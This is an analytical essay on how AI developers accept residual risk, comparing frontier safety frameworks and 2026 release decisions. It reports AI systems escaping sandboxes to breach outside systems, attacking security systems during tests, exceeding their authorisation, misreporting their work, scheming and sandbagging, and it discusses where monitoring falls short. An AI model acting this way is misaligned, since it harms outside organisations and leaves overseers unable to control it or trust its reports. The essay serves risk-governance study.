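In September 2025, Google added explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Under version 3.1 of the framework, a model that reaches no threshold automatically counts as acceptable. Nobody has to accept its residual risk, so whoever concludes that the model is below the thresholds in effect makes the decision.

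A model that reaches a misuse threshold, such as the one for cyberattacks, has to pass two tests. For the security test, Google must either have protected the weights to the level it recommends or judge its protection adequate on other grounds. For example, it may judge the protection adequate because it matches that of similar models, or because the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

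The deployment test requires that safeguards have reduced the residual risk to "an acceptable level". Staff consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have misused similar models, and what other public models can do. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk.

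This criterion is nearly circular, because Google accepts a risk if it finds the risk acceptable. Two reviewers could follow the framework, look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and says it balances safety with innovation. Some subjectivity is reasonable given how hard these risks are to measure, but it makes the choice of reviewer very important.

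Google calls the reviewer the "appropriate governance function". That could be one executive or a committee, and could include people responsible for the product's launch. In the framework's one-paragraph section on governance, Google says it has clearly defined responsibilities at all levels, legal, compliance and safety reviews, and "escalation procedures". An outsider can't tell from this whether the people who accept a risk also estimated it, or what an employee who disagrees with them can do.

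For misuse risks, Google's deployment test covers only external releases. For the risks from AI research and loss of control, it also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development. Once Google has judged the security adequate, it can therefore keep training a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research. If a model above a critical threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities.

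### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework around risk reports in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, as well as internal models whose risks from misalignment (harmful goals or behaviour in the AI itself) or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports.

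For each type of threat, the report has to describe what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much absolute risk remains. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. The overall assessment could reveal a problem like that of the five passing entries, but this is hard to check because Anthropic doesn't have to express the total as a number.

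Anthropic's criterion has no upper limit on risk like the one in HSE's scheme, so the company can in principle accept a very high risk if it expects the benefits to be greater. It also estimates those benefits itself and stands to gain from some of them.

Anthropic's experts draft the risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The policy has no procedure for disagreements between the two officers.

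This makes the Responsible Scaling Officer an accepting authority, which was unclear under the older policy. The officer also oversees the policy's implementation, interprets its wording and receives reports of violations. Campos and colleagues wanted a chief risk officer to stay out of risk decisions, but Anthropic has given one officer both oversight and a part in those decisions. This arrangement has some merit, because an adviser whom the chief executive can overrule may achieve less than an officer whose approval the policy requires.

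Anthropic's staff can report a breach anonymously, and can choose to send the report to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about that officer can go to a board member. At least 200 employees see the full risk report. An employee who thinks the officers followed the rules but reached the wrong conclusion has fewer options, though the board and the trust receive the internal criticism along with the decision. An outside reviewer has to examine the risk report only if the trust asks for a review, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

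Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between two reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that judgement to publish an analysis, and employees may already be using the model by then. The next risk report has to discuss how Anthropic decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

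Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which resembles the action plan in a register. Its goals are public targets that Anthropic grades itself on but says are not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds as many ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as all the outsiders it pays to look for them combined. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026, and it keeps the original wording online for comparison.

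### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Earlier versions of the policy had a stricter rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks below acceptable levels. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

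This is the rule R(k, s) ≤ T from the register, where T is the company's own tolerance. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 of its policy, dated 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

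Some arithmetic shows what the argument needs. Take the ten developers from the earlier example, whose independent risks of 1% a year combine to about 9.6%. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the combined risk falls to about 8.6%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it makes the other nine more dangerous. The break-even point is the risk p at which

1 − (1 − p)⁹ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰,

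which gives p ≈ 1.11%. So if each of the other nine went from 1% to more than 1.11%, the pause would do more harm than good. If the developer that paused had been safer than the rest, with a risk of 0.5%, the others would only have to reach about 1.06%.

These are small changes, so Anthropic's argument isn't far-fetched, but it depends on how rivals react, which nobody has measured. A pause by a leading developer might make competitors rush, or it might persuade some of them, or a government, to slow down. If they slowed down, the combined risk would fall by more than the developer's own 1%.

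Any developer can make this argument, and most probably think they are more careful than their competitors. If all ten reason this way, none pauses, and the combined risk stays at 9.6%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly criticizes frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, because they could let standards weaken across the industry. GovAI's verdict on version 3.0 was mixed.

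Anthropic limits this kind of reasoning. If the risk from other companies' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If it relies on such a comparison and considers the industry-wide risk high, it must describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Google lets its staff make the same comparison without any of these conditions.

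Anthropic has kept parts of its pause pledge, but they depend on competitors. It will delay development or deployment if it has a model capable of automating AI research and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It then has to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but this duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Several companies now release models of similar ability, so such evidence would be hard to get. Anthropic will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. In April 2026 it added that it might also pause in other cases, which leaves that choice to its own judgement.

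Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic required this of itself under its old policy, but under the new one the public mostly has to rely on the company's willingness to do so.

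The old pledge was arguably never very binding. Anthropic's board could change it then and can change the policy now, after consulting the trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The same two people accept risks and propose changes to the rules for accepting them. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were minor, and it lists them all in a changelog, which many developers don't provide.

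Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026 it revised the policy to address a case in which AI dramatically speeds up progress but other factors slow it by as much, so that the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a constant pace doesn't suggest that. This is reasonable, but it means Anthropic narrowed, or at least clarified, the criterion while its models were moving towards it. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial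 Times* report.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own approach to severe risks. It tracks three areas of capability, and its general test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

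The Governance Framework refers readers to Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for who decides on deployment. Under Appendix B, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk, and the board can reverse that decision. OpenAI therefore separates the people who assess a risk from the person who accepts it. Google may do the same but doesn't show that it does. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and chief executive still all work for the company that wants to launch the product.

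The Governance Framework covers risks of severe harm, including those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets none for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but like Google, it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

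OpenAI says it treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. Both practices make errors more likely to lead to unnecessary safeguards than to missing ones, but they don't settle whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable.

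Of the three companies, OpenAI comes closest to promising to record what belongs in a risk register's acceptance field. It documents why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate the justification. For example, OpenAI might accept a model's risks because the model can't reliably evade monitoring. If a later test showed that it could, anyone with the document would know that the acceptance had lapsed. OpenAI doesn't promise to record the rest of the field, such as who accepted the risk and which safeguards they turned down.

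The justification can also go out of date. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reason to believe that the grounds for accepting the risk have been materially undermined, for example by further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether to update the report. It can decide not to if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The second exception is convenient for OpenAI but a bit odd, because customers may keep using the old model after the new one is released.

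The Governance Framework assigns responsibility mostly to companies and boards. OpenAI OpCo LLC has to comply with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the EU's code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. A regulator can see from this which company to fine, but not which person accepted a particular risk.

The rules also apply mainly to models OpenAI has released. They cover internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI has since put more weight on the risks of developing and testing models internally. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, it said these risks grow as models become more capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

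In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the document, which largely dates from 2023. OpenAI also announced new monitoring of its models, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says adds about 20% to the computing power the company needs. A safeguard that uses this much computing power is a good test of a rule about residual risk, because under "sufficiently minimize" someone has to decide whether a version that uses less would be enough.

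The old version stayed in force in the meantime. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI applied its cybersecurity threshold to a new model, Astra, on 1 September. In early November, the most recent items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included no new framework, so the rewrite was probably unfinished.

It is also unclear who at OpenAI now estimates these risks. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The Governance Framework lists the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it. If the *Financial Times* is right, OpenAI reorganised the staff who assess catastrophic risk shortly before it began to rewrite the rules they worked under.

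### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria. Each score runs from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for a practice that could hardly be better. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each group, SaferAI gave more weight to the criteria it considered more important.

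Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups, so its overall score is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%.

OpenAI's framework scored 33%, the second highest of the 12. The median was 18%, and Cohere's was the lowest at 8%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the developers could improve a lot by copying each other.

The gap is widest in governance, where the median score is 20% and the combined best practice would reach 75%. Governance is probably also the easiest part to fix, because writing down who makes a decision doesn't require solving a scientific problem. Even so, the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 developers scored 0% on internal audit. The study found that most frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

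All 12 developers in the study scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. This matters for risk acceptance because, according to the study, a company without a stated tolerance still has one. It follows from the safeguards the company chooses, but outsiders can't see it or notice if it gets looser.

The scores measure what a framework promises, so a careful company that publishes little can score lower than a careless one that promises a lot. They don't measure whether a promised practice is any good. A company gets credit for a capability threshold even if it is too high to be useful. The researchers marked down phrases such as "we may consider", which explains some of the results. Meta scored 21% and Google 20%, although another assessor, AI Lab Watch, used a broader set of evidence and gave Meta 5% and Google 20%.

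SaferAI isn't a neutral judge of the standard either. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study. A developer with a different but sensible approach to risk could lose points for it. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42, which came third, write its framework. However, the researchers published their reasons for every score.

Some of the scores are out of date. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the pause pledge. The current version would probably lose points for dropping the pledge and gain some for the risk reports, and the net effect is hard to guess. Google has since published version 3.1 of its policy, and OpenAI has added the Governance Framework.

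### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon

Microsoft leaves the final decision to its executive officers or their delegates. Delegation is normal in a company of that size, but a delegate may be much closer to the product than an executive officer, so the rule's value depends on who the delegate is. Microsoft scored 75% for naming risk owners but only 38% for decision-making as a whole.

The table shows these four developers alongside the other three. The percentages come from the study. Those for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI predate the rules in the second column, except for OpenAI's Appendix B.

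| Developer | Published rule or finding closest to the acceptance decision | Risk analysis and evaluation | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether benefits justify the risks; the board and trust must also approve if comparison with rivals is important | 21% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate decides, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; OpenAI documents why the risk is acceptable | 28% | 35% | 33% |
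| Meta | Describes scenarios for each catastrophic outcome and how a model could contribute to them | 27% | 15% | 21% |
| Google | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable | 21% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates decide | 13% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | Indicates that attacks on its models by testers may reveal new risks | 16% | 21% | 18% |
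| xAI | Removed the specific capability thresholds that its draft contained | 21% | 16% | 16% |

Meta's profile is almost the reverse of Microsoft's, with one of the best scores for analysing risks and one of the lower ones for governance. In one of its scenarios, a model breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help. Such a specific outcome makes it easier to tell later whether a model has reached it, but this doesn't help much if nobody outside the company can tell who decides whether to take the risk.

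Amazon scored close to the median in every group. In three frameworks, including Amazon's, the researchers found a hint that testing might reveal kinds of risk the company hadn't thought of, but none of the three commits its company to a process for finding them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how much can change between a draft and a final rule. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 did not. In July 2025, between the two, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. The thresholds may have been badly chosen, and a company is entitled to revise a draft. But xAI released a model that failed its proposed test and then published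 a framework without the test, and outsiders can't tell from the final text whether anyone there decided to accept the risk.

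## Explicit and implicit acceptance, compared on decisions made in 2026

xAI began running the residual risk of Grok 4 on the day it released the model, whether or not anyone there had decided to. By ISO's definition that may not count as acceptance, but a risk that nobody decided on is just as dangerous to the people who bear it, so it helps to have a name for running one. Implicit acceptance means going ahead with a risk although nobody has recorded a decision to run it. Explicit acceptance is a recorded decision by a named authority to run a stated residual risk, with reasons.

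### What makes an acceptance explicit

A full record has six parts: a named authority, a stated residual risk, a criterion set in advance, reasons, conditions and a review date. The invented entry for the coding assistant contains all six.

The stated risk probably matters most, because the other parts refer to it. If a company calls a risk "acceptable" without saying how large it is, nothing that happens later can show that the company was wrong.

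The distinction between explicit and implicit acceptance only concerns whether somebody decided, and whether other people can check what they decided. An executive could make a terrible decision with full documentation, such as signing for a 5% chance of a pandemic. A company can also implicitly accept a risk that happens to be tiny.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, report that the petroleum industry often draws a similar line between "known" and "unknown" risks. A known risk is one that the company has formally documented, along with either a plan to mitigate it or an explicit signoff by management. An unknown risk is one that the institution didn't expect, even if someone who works there knew about it. People who investigate accidents and near misses try to move risks from unknown to known.

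Under this scheme, a plan to fix a risk can replace a signature accepting it, so nobody has to sign for the risk until the fix is made. For example, if a new valve is due in March, the company still runs the risk of the old one until then, and somebody ought to sign for those months too.

Collman and colleagues also reviewed five AI developers' frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company considered acceptable. They think that building superintelligent AI with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, so they were unlikely to be lenient, but anyone can check this finding. The newer frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't contain such a figure either.

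In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan say that developers accept residual risk implicitly, through things like safety documents, system cards (reports on a model's test results and safeguards) and model releases. One of their examples is a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. The scheming that remains may be part of the residual risk the developer accepts. But a tenfold reduction looks like good news, and a developer can easily publish it without anyone signing to accept the remaining risk.

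A developer that publishes a long system card and then releases the model shows that it was willing to go ahead, but readers have to infer what risk it accepted. They usually can't tell which test result would have stopped the release.

### How developers accept risks without deciding to

Sometimes nobody has written the risk down. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured, so the company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This turned an unknown risk into a known one, and OpenAI seems to have done it quickly. But nobody there could have made an informed decision about the failures before they appeared.

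A developer can also list a risk without estimating it. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive AI but left them out of its commitments because the company thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. Collman and colleagues appreciate the openness but reject the reason. In their view, a developer could justify leaving persuasion out by showing that the chance of it causing a catastrophe is below some percentage. Poor understanding can't support that claim and, if anything, widens the range of possible risks, including at the high end.

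More often a developer does test for a risk and then treats the result as if it were an estimate. Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds as the best current practice among companies for deciding on acceptance, but find that developers often leave out a safety margin for errors in testing. Suppose that one new model in ten has some dangerous ability, and that the test misses a fifth of the models that have it but raises no false alarms. The share of dangerous models among those that pass is

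(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

A developer that releases every model that passes therefore accepts a 2.2% chance with each release that the model is dangerous and lacks the safeguards it needs. Collman and colleagues expect that highly capable models will be able to deliberately underperform on such tests. If this caused the test to miss 60% of dangerous models, the chance would rise to about 6%. The share of models that pass would rise only from 92% to 96%, so the developer might not notice the change.

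Someone who edits a criterion so that a model passes also accepts a risk, even though the edit looks like drafting. A developer has a reason to raise a threshold if it learns that an attack would do less damage than it feared, but not if it has only learned that its next model will exceed the threshold. OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. The timing was awkward, but the changes that Free Press Journal describes mostly make the framework stricter, and OpenAI judged its next model by the old thresholds.

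Finally, many small approvals can add up to a risk that nobody approved. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks focus on individual risks, and that the criteria for accepting all of them together are often absent or implicit. The same thing can happen over time, because developers tend to compare each model with the one before. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, then after 12 releases the risk has grown by a factor of

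1.1¹² ≈ 3.1.

Twelve people may each have approved a modest increase, and none of them approved a tripling.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with conditions

The fullest public record of a decision in 2026 starts with OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026. In it, the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

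On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. In the same announcement, OpenAI stated that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and that month it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

| Part of an explicit acceptance | OpenAI's announcement of 1 September |
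|---|---|
| Named authority | None; the judgement is what "we believe" |
| Stated residual risk | Two routes to harm (misuse by attackers, unauthorised action by the model), with no estimate of either |
| Criterion fixed beforehand | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as in the framework of April 2025 |
| Reasons | Test results for refusals, alignment and monitoring |
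| Conditions | Advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers at first; extra monitoring for everyone |
| Review date | None, though OpenAI promises further testing |

The conditions are the strongest part of OpenAI's decision, because the company avoided some of the risk, instead of accepting it, by keeping Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from most customers. It planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Each widening changes the risk, so strictly it needs its own acceptance.

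The reasons are specific, but they don't establish the residual risk. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. Refusals are only one layer, and other safeguards should catch some of the rest. To get from 8.5% to a yearly risk, someone would also have to estimate how many capable attackers will try, how many will get past every layer, and how much damage they will do. OpenAI may well have made such estimates internally.

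Another test measured whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a big improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 runs, that chance is about 5% when p is 3%, so a rate of up to roughly 3% is still plausible after 100 clean runs. A thousand clean runs would lower that limit to about 0.3%. OpenAI ran the test in a simulation, and a real task might give the model reasons to attack that the test didn't.

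OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, largely because it was better at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* later reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software or services the victim relies on. The two results could both be right, since the tests put the model in different situations. OpenAI may have known of the institute's finding before release, because it had promised in August to have government agencies test the model.

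A review clause would have been useful here. If OpenAI accepted the risk partly because Astra stays within its scope, this finding should have led it to reopen the decision. OpenAI commits in its Governance Framework to recording such grounds, so a record may exist. OpenAI's published material amounts to a fairly good justification for accepting the risk, but outsiders can't see the acceptance itself.

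### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on how it reported its work to the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

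Mint reports, however, that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and a lower risk of unauthorised behaviour. The two are closely related because a model that keeps looking for a way round an obstacle will sometimes find one it was not supposed to use.

The refusal is evidence that OpenAI's bar can stop a release. Until a model fails, outsiders can't tell a demanding criterion from one that everything passes. OpenAI also gave something up by holding the model back, because its developer conference was the next day. But the company had added two other models to the GPT-6 family the week before and promised more, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A company with several models to sell can hold one back more easily than a company with a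 single flagship.

A refusal needs nearly the same record as an acceptance. Jain gave reasons in public, but not a number for how often a model may misreport its work, and it isn't clear who made the decision. Suppose OpenAI retrains the model and releases it next spring. If it recorded in September that the model misreported its actions in 4% of tests, and that the limit was 1%, a reviewer can check whether the new version passes. Without those figures, the reviewer can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI relaxed the limit. This could matter fairly soon, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back "when we need more time", which sounds more like a postponement than a final refusal.

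OpenAI also refused only one use of GPT-6.1 Astra. The announcements don't settle whether its staff may use the model internally, where a habit of exceeding the model's authority would be a problem too. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for what looked like a unilateral decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. Anyone making that decision, inside or outside the company, would need the missing numbers.

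### Two ratings for Claude Opus

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5, and released both. It stated residual risk more directly than OpenAI did for Astra. Anthropic also deserves credit for reporting a higher risk for the later model, since a company that only wanted to reassure people would have kept the old wording.

The change from "very low" to "low" doesn't show how much the risk rose. If "very low" means a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year and "low" means 1 in 1,000, the risk rose a hundredfold. If they mean 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000, it only doubled. These figures are invented, but both pairs fit the ordinary use of the words. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year, so "low" would be five times that limit in the first example and exactly at it in the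 second.

Readers also can't tell from the rating alone why assessors raised a risk from "very low" to "low". The assessors may have found a new problem in the model, or a more capable model may have made their old evidence less convincing. The right response is to fix the model in the first case and to run better tests in the second.

Anthropic's policy does better than OpenAI's announcement on authority because it specifies which two officers decide. It does less well on the criterion because it sets no upper limit on risk. A risk rated "low" was accepted, and one rated "moderate" might be too if the benefits looked large enough. The rating does not limit risk unless Anthropic decides in advance which rating would stop a release.

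Misalignment is also only one of the risks. A perfectly obedient model can still help a criminal, so accepting a "low" misalignment risk doesn't mean accepting the model's overall risk.

### Test agents that reached real systems

Several of the year's incidents began in tests and training runs that were supposed to affect nobody outside the company, rather than in deliberate releases. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research later reviewed the attack. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, Mint reports. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but the organisations whose systems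 the agents entered had not agreed to take part in a test.

The developers clearly knew in a general way that an agent might get out, because a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted software) is meant to prevent that. If they had also written the risk down, with the sandbox as the planned safeguard, an oil company would call it a known risk. The published accounts don't show whether anyone had estimated how likely the sandbox was to fail, or had signed off on running the tests with that chance of failure. OpenAI has since concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

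OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that before the Hugging Face attack, the company's monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI considered these the highest-risk work and did not monitor every other run in which a model could use tools. Somebody had therefore ranked the risks and left some uncovered, which is normal when monitoring is expensive. OpenAI doesn't link the attack to this gap. Still, leaving a run unmonitored means accepting its risk, and it's unclear from the company's account who did so or whether anyone saw it as a decision that needed approval.

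OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the company had adequate safeguards but wasn't using them in that test. There can be a good reason for this, since testers often have to switch off safeguards to find out the most a model can do. But it also means that a model poses some of its greatest risks during safety testing. An explicit risk acceptance should therefore record any decision to remove safeguards for a test.

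Nobody could have listed the exact route the agents took in the attack, but a developer could have written the entry "a test agent reaches a real outside system" before any of these tests. Such an entry needs an owner, a rough estimate and a note of what would limit the damage. Some developers may have written one. Their internal registers aren't public, so outsiders can't distinguish a developer that recorded the risk and misjudged it from one that never recorded it.

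By September OpenAI could no longer have called the risk unknown, since it had tightened its rules the month before. Under the new rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sets off a top-priority alert, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 20 September the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but according to Mint the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If that alert was top-priority, the run continued for roughly two hours longer than the rule allowed.

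When a condition fails, the acceptance that depended on it should lapse. OpenAI more or less acted as though its acceptance had lapsed when it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI also built a "control room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This may not address the main problem, because a faster way to halt the model would have saved very little time if most of the delay in September came from people deciding what to do.

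### Release, internal use or the start of training

Developers' published rules mostly place the acceptance decision at release, but all of these incidents happened before then. Outsiders can't misuse a model until they have access to it, so release is about the right time to decide whether to accept that risk. But thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and a model can act without authorization during training.

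OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does cover part of this earlier period. If a model under development reaches a Critical threshold, the company requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. The difficulty is that the rule takes effect only when someone has measured the capability, and by then the model already has it. Suppose that training carries a 0.01% chance of a serious escape each day, that testers discover the dangerous capability after 60 days, and that stricter safeguards then cut the daily risk tenfold for another 60 days. The total is approximately

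60 × 0.01% + 60 × 0.001% = 0.66%,

and 91% of it falls in the days before the rule applied. The real share would probably be lower, since a model is less dangerous early in training, but the pattern would be similar.

Acting on suspicion helps. On 7 August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused internal Astra work that didn't meet its stricter controls. It concluded 25 days later that the model had reached that level.

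A developer could go further and require a signed acceptance before training starts. One objection is that the signature would rest on a forecast, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. An authority could reduce this problem by approving training only as far as the next checkpoint, on the condition that the model stays below a stated level of ability, and then deciding again with new test results.

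*Clear, Compelling Arguments* supports an early start by comparing AI to aircraft. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The paper criticises existing safety cases for AI because they mostly argue that a finished model behaved well in tests. It also objects to a separate safety case for each stage, since the stages affect one another. For example, a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read may improve its performance but will weaken any monitoring after release that depends on reading that reasoning. One continuous record with a new signature at each stage would avoid this problem.

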